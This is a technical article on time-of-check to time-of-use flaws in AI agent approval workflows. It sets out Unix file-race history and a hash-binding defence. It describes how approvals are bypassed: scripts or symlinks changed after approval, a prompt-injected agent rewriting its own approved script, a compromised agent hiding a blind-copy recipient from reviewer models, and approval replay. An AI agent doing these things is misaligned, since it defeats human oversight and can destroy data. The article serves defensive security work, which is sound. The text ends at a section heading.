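# Approving a script and running a script: time-of-check to time-of-use flaws in AI agent approval workflows

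## What a script approval covers and how the script can change afterwards

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Because some actions can do lasting damage, many agents stop and ask for approval before a risky one. An approval is a recorded decision that the stated action may run. Usually a person decides, but some systems use an automatic reviewer, which may itself be a language model. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

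An approval can fail even when the person reads carefully and judges well, because what they read can change before the script runs. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, and they knew it from Unix programs long before there were agents. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw generally as a program checking a resource's state before using it, when that state can change between the check and the use in a way that invalidates the check. Here the check is the approval and the use is the execution. The gap is the time between them, and drift is any change in what the approved action would do that happens during the gap.

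### From proposal to execution

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, reduces a coding agent's loop to four steps: the model proposes, the harness checks, the human approves, and the tool executes. The harness is the software around the model, and it checks proposals against rules the owner has set. For example, an allowlist contains commands that may run without approval, and any other command triggers an approval prompt.

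*Exec approvals*, part of the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, describes more fully what happens next. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts, and its owner has to turn them on. A central process, the gateway, then sends each request to the people authorized to approve it, either on their screens or through a chat service such as Slack or Telegram. OpenClaw's dialog includes the command with its arguments, the working directory and the agent's identifier. After someone approves the request, the gateway forwards the command to the execution host, the machine that will run it, which may not be the machine the approver is using.

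Designs differ in what the agent does while a request awaits approval. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the whole execution pauses and resumes only after an explicit or automatic approval. OpenClaw's command tool instead returns at once with an approval number, and the request stays open until there is a decision or a timeout; a timeout counts as a denial. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) recommends a similar design for business software, in which the agent gets a pending number and may turn to other tasks, so that one risky operation does not hold up everything else. But the agent can then also keep editing files, possibly in the same folder, while a person considers its request.

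The operating system receives a command as an argument list, or argv, which holds the program name and its arguments as separate items rather than as one line of text. For the command `sh ./deploy.sh`, the list has two items. The first, `sh`, starts the shell, an interpreter that reads instructions from a text file and carries them out. The second, `./deploy.sh`, is the script operand, which names the file to read.

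### The same command at 10:00 and at 10:05

Suppose a developer asks an agent to put a new version of a website on a test server. The agent writes `deploy.sh` and proposes to run it. The developer reads the file, finds nothing wrong and approves at 10:00. The execution host is still running an earlier job. Something rewrites the file at 10:04, and the host runs the command at 10:05.

| Time | Event | Command text | What the script would do |
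|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer approves | `sh ./deploy.sh` | Copy the site to the test server |
| 10:04 | The file changes on disk | `sh ./deploy.sh` | Copy the site, then delete the customer database |
| 10:05 | The host runs the command | `sh ./deploy.sh` | Copy the site, then delete the customer database |

An auditor who later compares the approved command with the executed one will find them identical. The code that runs is still different from the code the developer read, because the approval contained only the file's name. The shell opens the file when it starts, at 10:05, and reads whatever is there at that time.

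Protecting the command text therefore does not protect the script's contents. OpenClaw stores the exact argument list and working directory with the approval, and its gateway rejects the run if the caller has since changed the command. This stops an agent from getting approval for one command and sending another, but it does not detect a script whose contents change while its name stays the same. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) records this flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.8. The stored snapshot in *Agent-First Tool API* has the same limit unless it includes the script's contents, because it is meant to prevent "parameter drift", and the parameter in this example is a path, which does not change.

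The script that a file name refers to can change even if nobody edits the file. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another path, and someone with write access to the folder can point it elsewhere. If `deploy.sh` is such a link, pointing it at a different script at 10:04 has the same effect as rewriting the script. In MITRE's textbook example, a privileged program checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name, and an attacker puts a symbolic link in the file's place between the two calls. Both calls take a file name rather than a handle (a reference to one particular open file), so they aren't guaranteed to reach the same file.

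### What has to be true for the flaw to exist

An approval workflow has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw only when the approval refers to something changeable, someone other than the approver can change it, and nothing checks before the run that the contents still match what was approved.

Whether a reference can point to different code after approval depends on the kind of name it uses. CodeQL, a tool that scans code for security flaws, has a rule for automated workflows that fetch a contributor's code after a reviewer has approved it. A workflow that fetches the code by branch name gets whatever the branch holds at that moment, while one that uses a commit hash gets the version the reviewer saw. A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file's bytes, and with a secure hash function it is infeasible to find different bytes with the same value.

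The condition about other people's access is easy to underrate because `deploy.sh` may seem private when it sits on the developer's own laptop. Every program the developer starts normally runs with the developer's permissions, as does the agent unless someone has restricted it, so any of them can usually change the script if the developer can.

A system can compare a script's contents only if it kept something to compare them with. Binding means storing the exact values (hashes, paths, arguments) that are the only ones an approval is valid for, and re-verification means comparing the current state with those values immediately before execution. If the script changes after approval, a hash of the file changes too, but a hash of the text `sh ./deploy.sh` stays the same. A signature is a value made with a private key that lets others verify who vouched for exact bytes. Kodathala and colleagues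 explain that anyone with the matching public key can verify a signature, and that nobody can make a new one by looking at old ones. But if the developer signs only the command line, the signature remains valid after the script changes.

### Who might change it

Several things could have rewritten the file in the timeline. One is another process on the same machine, such as malware, a synchronisation tool that restores an old copy, or a build step that regenerates the script. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) includes both malicious and accidental changes in its definition of the flaw for agents, in which an adversary or an external process modifies the environment between two steps and the agent's next action runs on a state it did not expect.

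A repository contributor can change the script without access to the machine. In CodeQL's example, an attacker submits legitimate code, waits for the approval and then changes the branch. The deploy script can be changed the same way if anything pulls the latest version of the repository between 10:00 and 10:05. If the approved action reads from the network, for example by fetching its script from a web address, whoever controls the remote server decides what runs, and the change leaves no trace on the developer's disk. Agents that operate a web browser face this problem constantly, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes work that found the problem in ten open-source browser agents.

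Of the parties listed that could change a script after approval, only the agent itself has no close counterpart in older software. Agents read emails, web pages, documents and tool output, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that this material may contain malicious instructions, which the agent can end up following. An agent that has read such a page at 10:02 may rewrite `deploy.sh` at 10:04, when the approval is already on record. Because the agent wrote the file, another edit looks like ordinary work. In the older Unix cases, the attacker had to be another program racing the one that made the check, but here the agent that requested approval can also be the one that tampers with the script.

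A colleague can also change an approved script without meaning any harm, by correcting what looks like a typo in the server's address. The host then runs code that the approver never saw.

### Misleading prompts and incomplete checks

Kodathala and colleagues sort approval failures by whether they occur in what the approver sees, what the approver's device signs, or what the system executes afterwards. For scripts, the last category is worth dividing further into drift, where the code changed after approval, and cases where the code was already there but nobody examined it, because the two need different remedies.

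One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the command would still cause harm if every file and server stayed as it was at the moment of approval. If it would not, drift caused the harm. Otherwise, either the prompt showed the wrong thing or the check covered only part of what runs.

Many published flaws are of the wrong-prompt kind. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes how OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the items in a command's argument list before displaying the command, then ran the untrimmed list. The operating system treats a program name that ends in a space as a different name, so the approver could see one program while another ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes a case that looks more like the deploy example and is often confused with it. The security firm Wiz put a symbolic link with a harmless file name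 into a repository and pointed it at a developer's login keys. In several assistants, the dialog showed only the harmless name, and the approved edit went to the keys. The link pointed there before the prompt appeared and never changed, so freezing the disk would not have helped.

How much the display matters is clear from an experiment by Kodathala and colleagues. A user asks for a report to go to the boss, and a compromised agent adds a blind copy to another address and leaves that out of its description. All 15 language models that acted as reviewers approved the request on the agent's description. When trusted software built the prompt from the actual call, all 15 refused. (The experiment had no human approvers, so it is no evidence about how people would have done.)

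Incomplete checks are harder to spot, since everything on the screen may be accurate. Wang gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code permission for one exact command, `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes in the version history. The repository contained a hook, a script that git runs automatically before each commit, and this hook added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a notes file that the permission did not cover. In 8 of those 9, the agent had issued exactly the approved command. There was no attacker, and the hook did not change between permission and run. Wang planted the hook for the test, and the paper is a working draft that has not been peer reviewed, so the 45% rate is no guide to how often this happens in ordinary repositories. The case does show that a command can match its approval exactly and still do something nobody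 reviewed.

These failures can also occur together. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), OpenClaw at one stage bound some script files to their approvals but missed those of certain script runners, including tsx and jiti. The harm would come from rewriting a script after its approval, which would succeed because the check did not cover that file. Comparing `deploy.sh` with its approved contents just before the run catches the change at 10:04. This comparison does not help with a misleading prompt, and it helps with an incomplete check only if someone extends it to the missed files.

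### From microseconds to minutes

When a conventional program checks a file and opens it in the next instruction, the gap may last microseconds. An attacker usually needs many attempts to make a change within that gap, and an innocent change will almost never happen then. The gap is longer with agents because the model has to process one result before it generates the next step. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace.

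Waiting for a person makes the gap much longer, since the approver may be in a meeting or may see the request on a phone and answer it later. Software that allows for this delay has to handle the request, the decision and the run as separate steps, so the run may not start right after the approval. The host may be busy or offline, or the agent may have moved on to something else. In the example the gap is five minutes, about 175 times the interval that Lilienthal and Hong measured. An attacker with that much time needs no skill in timing. Accidental changes also become likely, because five minutes is ample time for a colleague to push a change in a busy repository.

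The script is vulnerable from the moment the developer reads it. If the developer reads it at 9:57 and approves it at 10:00, a rewrite at 9:59 does the same damage as one made after approval. A system that records the file's contents at approval will record the rewritten version, so a later check will find a match even though the developer read a different version.

A faster approver makes it less likely that a script will change before it runs, but the script still can. MITRE lists shortening the interval between check and use as a possible mitigation, but says this "will not fix the problem" and only makes an attack harder. An automatic reviewer that answers within a second or two shortens the gap to about the length that Lilienthal and Hong found between tool calls, but a program can rewrite a short script in a small fraction of that time.

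## Time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, from Unix files to AI agents

Unix programs had this problem with gaps of a few microseconds between check and use, and attempts to fix it showed which remedies last. The idea is older than most Unix systems. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) takes its definition from a 1974 paper by McPhee on an IBM mainframe operating system. MITRE's CWE-367 covers any resource whose state can change, but much of the research concerns files, especially one pair of file operations.

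### Checking a file and then opening it

A Unix program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, but a setuid program runs with the permissions of the program file's owner. The owner is often root, the administrator account that can read and change every file. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a printing program that needs root's permissions to put jobs into a queue users cannot access, but should print only files the user is allowed to read. Because root can read every file, the program can't find out whether the user is allowed to read a file by trying to open it.

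In 1979 Unix gained a system call (a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system) named `access`, which seemed to solve this. It takes a file name and reports whether the user who started the program may use that file. If so, the program calls `open` with the same name. The kernel carries out each call as a unit, but other programs can act between the two. A user can exploit this with a symbolic link, as in MITRE's example. The user asks to print `report.txt`, a link to one of their own documents. After the check, they point the link at the system's password file, and the printing program prints that file instead.

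Engineers call this a race because the outcome depends on who acts first. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004), the paper Borisov and colleagues were replying to, mentions a 1993 security advisory that documented this race in xterm, a widely used terminal program. It also quotes the warning in the `access` manual page on FreeBSD, a Unix-like system, that the call "should never be used".

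Dean and Hu call a 1996 article by Bishop and Dilger the standard paper on the subject. Bishop and Dilger analyzed the xterm case, described formally when such a race occurs, and built a tool that searches C source code for it. According to Borisov and colleagues, the tool looks for sequences of file operations whose arguments are written identically. It does not follow values through the program, so it can miss a race in which the same file name is stored in two differently named variables. Such a tool would also miss the race in the deploy example, because the check and the use are in separate programs.

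The race was common. Wei and Pu, in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (2005), list 224 pairs of file system calls that may allow it, and found new cases in everyday tools such as the text editors vi and emacs. Tsafrir and colleagues cite Wei and Pu's count of 20 public advisories between 2000 and 2004, 11 of them for flaws that gave an attacker root permissions. By September 2007, the US National Vulnerability Database held 450 reports of symbolic link attacks.

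### Names and open files

On Unix, the kernel keeps a record for each file, called an inode, and folders contain entries that connect names to inodes. Anyone who can write to a folder can change its entries, so the same name can lead to different inodes at different times. The kernel looks up the path again every time a program uses the name. When a program opens a file, however, it receives a handle, called a file descriptor, that stays with the same inode until the program closes it, whatever happens to the name.

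Most lasting remedies depend on the difference between file names and handles. Tsafrir and colleagues report a proposal by Mazières and Kaashoek that programs do all access checks on handles rather than names. If a program checks and uses the same handle, time may still pass between the two steps, but nobody can substitute another file in that time.

The redirected name can be a folder earlier in the path. Many sites run a job that deletes old files from `/tmp`, a folder that all users share. In an example from Tsafrir and colleagues, the job confirms that a subfolder is a real folder rather than a symbolic link, then deletes a file inside it by name. If a user replaces the subfolder between those steps with a link to a system folder, the job deletes a system file. Linux and FreeBSD have an option that makes `open` fail when the last name in a path is a symbolic link, but it doesn't check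 the folders before it. A check on `deploy.sh` that ignores the folders above it would have the same weakness.

A file handle is not enough to determine whether a user may read a file, because that also depends on the permissions of every folder along the path, which the file's own record does not include. A file marked as readable by everyone can sit in a folder that only its owner may enter. For this reason, Tsafrir and colleagues reject a published fix that opened the file first and then examined the handle to check whether the user had been entitled to read it.

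A file handle keeps referring to the same file, but the file's contents can change. If a program opens `deploy.sh` at 10:00 and someone then writes new text into that existing file, the program will read the new text at 10:05. Many editors instead save by writing a new file and giving it the old name, so the old handle still leads to the old text.

### The race in setuid scripts

An old Unix race involving scripts resembles the approval problem more closely than the printing example does. The first line of a script can name the interpreter that should read it. When a user starts such a script, the kernel opens the file, reads that line and starts the interpreter, giving it the script's name. The interpreter then opens the script by that name, so the kernel and the interpreter open the file at different times.

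If the script was marked setuid, older kernels gave the interpreter the permissions of the script's owner, based on the file the kernel had opened. A user could start the script through a symbolic link, then point the link to their own file before the interpreter opened it. The interpreter then ran the user's commands with the owner's permissions.

The owner had set the setuid mark to approve one particular script for privileged use, but the privilege went to whatever file the script's name pointed to a moment later. An approval of `sh ./deploy.sh` that stores only the command has the same flaw. Linux avoids the old race by ignoring the setuid mark on scripts. Some other Unix systems still honor the mark, but the kernel passes the interpreter an open file handle instead of the name.

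### Repeated checks and the odds of winning

A change to the kernel would fix the `access` race. Dean and Hu suggest a version of `open` that applies the user's own permissions, so that the check and the opening happen in a single step. But programmers who support many existing systems cannot rely on such a change, and Dean and Hu wanted a solution that would work without it.

Dean and Hu began by proving that no fixed sequence of the usual calls is safe under three assumptions: the program can check the user's rights only through the file's name, no call both checks those rights and returns a handle, and the attacker can win every race. In the proof, the attacker puts a permitted file in place just before each call to `access` and swaps in the forbidden file just after it. Every check therefore applies to the permitted file, while all the other calls act on the same forbidden file, so comparing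 their results reveals no inconsistency, however often the program does it. Dean and Hu point out that the argument applies to anything that a program cannot check and acquire in one step.

Their defense makes it very unlikely that an attacker will win every race. The program calls `access` and `open` once, then repeats the pair k more times, each time confirming that it has opened the same file as before. The attacker has to switch the files between every two successive calls, so with 2k + 2 calls there are 2k + 1 races to win. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability of about p²ᵏ⁺¹.

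Take p = 0.1 and k = 7. The attacker must win 15 races in a row, and the chance of that is 0.1¹⁵, or one in a thousand million million. Dean and Hu suggested k = 7 because in their tests p ranged from roughly one in a million to one in ten. On a Linux machine with one processor, they won the unprotected race once in 1.5 million attempts. On a machine with two processors, which really can run the attacker and the victim at the same moment, they won it 117,573 times in a million. (That last rate gives a chance of about 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 7, slightly above the 10⁻¹⁵ they state, though the difference has no practical importance.)

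To measure the effect of the extra rounds, Dean and Hu inserted pauses of random length into the program, which made the races much easier for the attacker to win. On the Linux machine, the attacker succeeded in 99,992 of 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds, 43,479 with one, and 550 with five. So the protection multiplied from round to round, as long as the attacker lost a fair share of the races.

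Dean and Hu called the argument's assumption of independent, identical races "obviously not realistic", but did not think this mattered much, since the product of many small probabilities is small even when they differ. They worried more about an attacker who stayed exactly in step with the program. In a trial with fixed-length pauses, such an attacker won almost every time, even with several extra rounds. Dean and Hu therefore recommended random delays, so that an attacker could not predict when the next call would come.

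A year later, Borisov and colleagues showed how an attacker could still time the file switches to match the victim program's calls. The attacker chooses the file name that the victim will look up, and some names take much longer to look up than others. The kernel has to read each folder along the path, and if a folder is not in memory, it suspends the victim while it reads the folder from disk. Borisov and colleagues built what they call mazes, chains of folders and links so long that one lookup on Linux could pass through more than 80,000 folders. The victim spent most of its time waiting, which gave the attacker ample time to switch files. Unix also records when a symbolic link was last followed, so the attack program could tell when each of the victim's calls had started, even with random delays.

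With k = 7, the attack succeeded in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. Working backwards from the lowest figure, a 92% success rate over 15 races means that the attacker won each one about 99.4% of the time. The formula gives very different results for a value like that:

| Extra rounds (k) | Races to win | Success if p = 0.1 | Success if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 99% |
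| 1 | 3 | 0.1% | 97% |
| 7 | 15 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 86% |
| 100 | 201 | 10⁻²⁰¹ | 13% |

Adding more rounds did not stop the attack. At k = 100, it succeeded in 22 of 100 trials on Linux, 83 on Solaris and all 100 on FreeBSD. With larger mazes, it succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux at k = 1,000. Borisov and colleagues also broke a version of the defence that called `access` and `open` in an unpredictable order.

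The arithmetic was sound, but the estimate of p was wrong because it came from attackers who did not try to change the length of the gap. Tsafrir and colleagues quote a note from Hu's publication list in which he calls the scheme "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" but adds that the theory remains valid if attackers do lose races.

Dean and Hu had also expected the race to become harder for an attacker to win on single-processor machines as processors became faster, because a fast program gets more done before the system interrupts it. The attacker had won 1,316 of a million races on a workstation from the early 1990s, but only 14 on a newer FreeBSD machine. Borisov and colleagues concluded the opposite, because their attack makes a fast processor wait for a slow disk and becomes stronger as the difference in speed grows.

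Tsafrir and colleagues replied with a defence that also runs in ordinary programs and requires the attacker to win many races, but that mazes cannot defeat. They tested it against imaginary attackers far stronger than real ones, who instantly knew everything the defending program was doing, and reported that none succeeded. The next year, Cai, Gui and Johnson defeated it in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009). Their attack slows the victim inside a single call by overloading the kernel's table of recently used file names. It also beat an earlier defence by Tsyrklevich and Yee, in which the kernel watches for suspicious sequences of calls and suspends the interfering program.

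### Narrowing a gap and removing it

Each of these defences depended on a change being unlikely to fall inside the gap, and each time attackers found a way to make it more likely. Other remedies remove the opportunity altogether. Borisov and colleagues tested one in which the printing program starts a helper process that gives up root's permissions and opens the file as the user. The kernel checks the user's rights as part of opening the file, and the helper passes the file handle back to the printing program. On Linux this took 135 microseconds, compared with 30 for repeated checking at k = 7 and 393 at k = 100. Tsafrir and colleagues object that giving up permissions and passing handles work differently across Unix systems, so the method is less portable than Borisov and colleagues claim. This objection is about engineering effort and does not cast doubt on the method's safety where it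 works.

Narrowing the gap helps more against accidents than against attacks. If innocent edits to `deploy.sh` arrive at random moments, one is about 300 times less likely to fall within a gap of one second than within a gap of five minutes. For a team mainly worried about stray edits, that may be nearly as good as fixing the flaw. It is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker may be able to choose both when to make the change and how long the gap lasts. In an approval workflow, an attacker could lengthen the gap without anything as elaborate as a maze, for example by having a compromised agent send its request when the approver is likely to be at lunch.

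Dean and Hu's proof also applies to repairing an approval workflow by checking the file again. If the host rereads `deploy.sh` by name just before the run and then starts a shell that opens it by name, there is still a gap between the second check and the shell opening the file. This gap may be thousands of times shorter than the original, which is enough for many purposes, but someone who can change the file at the right moment can still make the shell run a different version from the one the host checked.

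### Measurements of agents

Much less research exists on this flaw in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a literature review from July 2026, sorts 39 papers into 17 categories and places only two papers under time-of-check to time-of-use. One author chose and sorted the papers, so the count covers only that selection, not the whole field.

The review argues that researchers have also been studying this problem under another name. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside software. A program may check a tool's description once, when it discovers the tool, and then trust the tool on every later call, even if the tool's behaviour has since changed. The review found no citations between the papers on this threat and the papers on time-of-check to time-of-use flaws.

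A third example in the review fits less well, because nothing changed between a check and a later action. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted a dialog about trusting it, which the review compares to an action getting ahead of its check. Comparing the files with an approved version would not have helped, because no approved version existed yet.

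#### TOCTOU-Bench

One of the two papers is Lilienthal and Hong's August 2025 study, the source of the 1.7-second gap between tool calls. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, takes its tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment in which agents handle simulated bank accounts, travel bookings, office documents and Slack messages. Lilienthal and Hong kept the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that need at least two tool calls and do not involve injected instructions. They checked each task's reference solution by hand for an early call that reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call that assumes it has not changed. They labelled 56 of the 66 as vulnerable.

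The share is so high largely because of the definition. The label means that a change could disrupt the plan, and most useful tasks involve finding something out and then acting on it, with most things able to change in between. The evaluation uses these labels and timings but no staged attacks, so it does not show how much harm a change does.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check early and act late, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest the effect was small because the requests were already so specific that the agent had little room to plan differently.

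Another defence was a monitor that used GPT-4o to identify, from the tool descriptions, which pairs of tools could form a check followed by a use. The monitor stopped the agent before it completed such a pair, but it missed too many vulnerable cases to be relied on much. It caught 25% of them in the reference solutions, or about 14 of the 56, and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned for itself. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates vulnerable cases from harmless ones, it scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively, where guessing scores 0.5. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these results to the monitor having only the tool descriptions, while the people who labelled the tasks also knew what the user had asked for.

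The last defence combined the two tools of a vulnerable pair into one, so that the second call could begin before the model processed the first result. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused calls as atomic, meaning that nothing can come between them, but another program could still change a message or a file in those 0.07 seconds. Fusing the tools also removes the point at which the model could stop because of the first result. This makes it a poor approach for approvals, where the interval exists so that a person can read the script and reject it.

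With all three defences in place, the flaw appeared in 8% of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made), down from 12%. If these percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number fell from about eight to about five, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion about the defences. Lilienthal and Hong also do not explain why the flaw appeared in only 12% of executed trajectories when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The timings are easier to interpret, though they come from a model that is now several generations old.

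#### Browser agents

The other paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), did stage the changes. It covers agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change while the model is deciding what to do. Jiang and colleagues say one step of reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds, several times the gap in the Slack tests.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built to change on a fixed schedule and five real websites that change on their own. Each case came with an instruction and a rule for judging the result. The attacker in their scenario controls only a web page that the agent visits. The user's machine has no malware, and the page contains no hidden instructions to the model.

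| What changes while the agent is planning | Example | Agents that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The layout of the page | A subscription pop-up appears over the link that the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| The data on the page | A ticket price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent, told to pay at most $600, has read it | 10 of 10 |
| How long a step remains valid | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

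Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood every layout change but failed in the remaining nine cases. Jiang and colleagues trace this difference to how agents specify a click. An agent that clicks at a screen position hits whatever is there at that moment, whereas an agent that refers to a specific page element either reaches that element or gets an error.

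This is close to the difference between a file name and a file handle, and it has the same limit. A reference to the "buy" button protects the agent if a different button appears in the same place, but not if the price beside the right button changes. Similarly, a file handle doesn't protect against new text in the right file. The expired passwords are a weaker example of this class of flaw, because the agent simply acts too late and nobody substitutes anything for what it saw. The usual result is a failed login.

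As a defence, Jiang and colleagues attached monitors to the page that record changes to its structure, text and layout while the agent is planning. Immediately before the action, the software checks this record, and if it shows any change, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, with ten runs of each case. All 14 cases went wrong in at least one run without the defence, and none did with it. Telling the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising, since a warning does not shorten the time between planning and acting or give the agent another look at the page.

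The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It also stops the agent for harmless changes such as a refreshed advertisement, and Jiang and colleagues accept that this will cause unnecessary alerts. Their main evaluation measures attacks stopped and time added, but not how often a user on an ordinary news site would have to deal with such an alert. If the agent stopped at every new advertisement, its owner would soon be tempted to switch the check off.

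A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check of the record and the click. Jiang and colleagues consider it impractical to exploit, because planning time is unpredictable and an attacker cannot know when the gap will occur. Dean and Hu made much the same argument about their random delays, but it failed once Borisov and colleagues found a way to watch the program as it ran. The argument may fail here too, because a web page can run its own code while an agent is using it. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have removed the gap, but they suggest that browsers could do so by accepting an action together with a condition, such as the price still being $500, and carrying out the action only if the condition holds at that moment.

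Both studies measure an agent that acts on its own outdated observations. Neither examines cases where a person reads and approves a script and the approval is then applied to a later version, so their failure rates don't measure how often script approvals go wrong. Scripts are in some ways easier to check than web pages, which change constantly for harmless reasons and leave software to guess which changes matter. An approved script normally has no reason to change before it runs, and comparing its bytes with the approved version will show whether it has.

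## Storing a hash with the approval and checking it again before the run

On the strictest view of approval, the developer who approved `deploy.sh` at 10:00 approved only the bytes they read. If one byte is different at 10:05, nobody has approved the changed script and it should not run.

The main argument for requiring an exact match is that the owner should decide whether a change matters. The owner turned on approvals because they did not want software to decide alone what runs. If the host finds that a script has changed but treats it as close enough to the approved one, software has made that decision. Even a small change can matter, since a single character in a deploy script can switch the target from the test server to the live one. Comparing bytes requires no judgment about the code. The owner will sometimes have to review another request because of a harmless edit, but a more tolerant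 rule could misjudge an edit and let unreviewed code run.

European payment law has a similar rule, which Kodathala and colleagues take as their model. The code a customer enters for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. *Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) states the principle for agents a little more loosely, requiring what runs to be "materially equivalent" to what the person reviewed. This allows differences that have no effect, such as formatting. But in a shell script even a space can change what a command does, so software would have to analyze the code to determine which differences are harmless. Kumar also accepts that someone may approve a whole task whose details can still change, as long as the prompt makes that clear.

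Kumar tested what happens when nothing compares the approved request with the executed one. In Agno AgentOS, a platform for running agents, an administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user who had requested it then continued the run with a transfer of 2,000 units to another destination. Agno checked that no approval was outstanding and that the call's identifier matched, but it did not compare the amount or the destination. The larger transfer went through in all five trials on each of seven releases, and Kodathala and colleagues later reproduced the flaw on two newer ones. When Kumar added a comparison with the approved request, the changed transfer failed and the unchanged one still worked. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, makes this comparison and rejected the change in all six trials.

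Other products vary too. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding Kodathala and colleagues could measure, three resisted this kind of substitution, one partly resisted it and four failed. Most of these tests changed the arguments of a call. Those arguments stay the same when someone rewrites `deploy.sh`, so the script needs its own hash.

### From the request to the run

For a script, the design has eight steps. The execution host reads and hashes the file both times.

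1. Resolve the command to a fixed plan: the argument list, the full path of the program, the working directory, the environment variables and the full path of the script.
2. Read the script once and keep the bytes in memory.
3. Compute a hash of those bytes.
4. Show the approver the plan and the same bytes.
5. If they approve, store the plan and the hash in an approval record, with the approver's identity, the time and a one-use identifier.
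6. When the run is due, resolve the plan again, read the script again and recompute the hash.
7. Refuse to run if anything differs from the record.
8. Mark the approval as used and start the script.

The system reads the script only once before approval, so the hash is of the text the developer saw. If the script changes during the review, its hash won't match the stored one when the system checks again at 10:05.

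The record for the deploy example might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
{
  "argv":        ["sh", "./deploy.sh"],
  "program":     "/usr/bin/dash",
  "directory":   "/home/dev/site",
  "env_hash":    "sha256:51b0...e7",
  "script":      "/home/dev/site/deploy.sh",
  "script_hash": "sha256:9c4e...12",
  "approver":    "dev@example.com",
  "approved_at": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z",
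  "one_use_id":  "f3a8...6d"
}
```

The program is `/usr/bin/dash` because on many Linux systems `sh` is a symbolic link to a shell called dash. Environment variables are settings that a program inherits when it starts. If `deploy.sh` reads the server name from one of them, changing that variable redirects the deployment without changing the script. The record contains only a hash of the variables because their values often include passwords. Some variables change between runs for unimportant reasons, so a practical system would start each script with a short, fixed set and hash only those.

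UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, describes a similar record with an expiry time. The record also lists preconditions, which are facts outside the file that must still be true at run time. In the slides' example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz for one student, and the approval holds only if nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

In pseudocode, the two halves of the procedure are short:

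```
request(argv, directory, env):
    plan   = resolve(argv, directory, env)
    script = read(plan.script)               # one read
    answer = ask_approver(plan, script)
    if answer is not "approve": stop
    save_record(plan, sha256(script), answer.approver, now(), new_id())

run(id, env):
    record = load_record(id)
    if record is missing or used: refuse
    if resolve(record.argv, record.directory, env) != record.plan: refuse
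    if sha256(read(record.script)) != record.script_hash: refuse
    if not mark_used(id): refuse             # succeeds only once
    execute(record.plan, env)
```

Suppose `deploy.sh` copies the site to the test server, `web1.example.com`, and the live site is on `web2.example.com`. At 10:04 something changes `web1` to `web2` in the script. At 10:05 the host loads the approval record and finds it unused. The argument list, program, directory, environment and script path all match. The host then reads the file, computes its hash, finds that it differs from the stored one, and stops the run before starting the shell. Even a one-character edit changes about half of the 256 bits in a SHA-256 hash on average, so the new hash does not resemble the old one.

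All the values have to match the same record. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives a formal counterexample showing that checking each value separately can fail even if every value comes from an honest approval. Suppose the developer approves the old script for the live server on Monday and an experimental script for the test server on Tuesday. A system that checks the script and the server separately will let the experimental script run on the live server, because the developer approved each of them at some point.

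The `mark_used` call must succeed only once, even if two processes make it at the same time. In five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approval worked a second time after they rolled back the agent's saved state, because the approval had no one-use identifier or expiry of its own. If the host marks the approval as used and then crashes before running the script, the developer must approve the script again. If the host runs the script first and crashes before marking the approval, the script may have run while its approval still looks unused, and a script that charges customers could then charge them twice.

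### Separate arguments, the right host and a protected record

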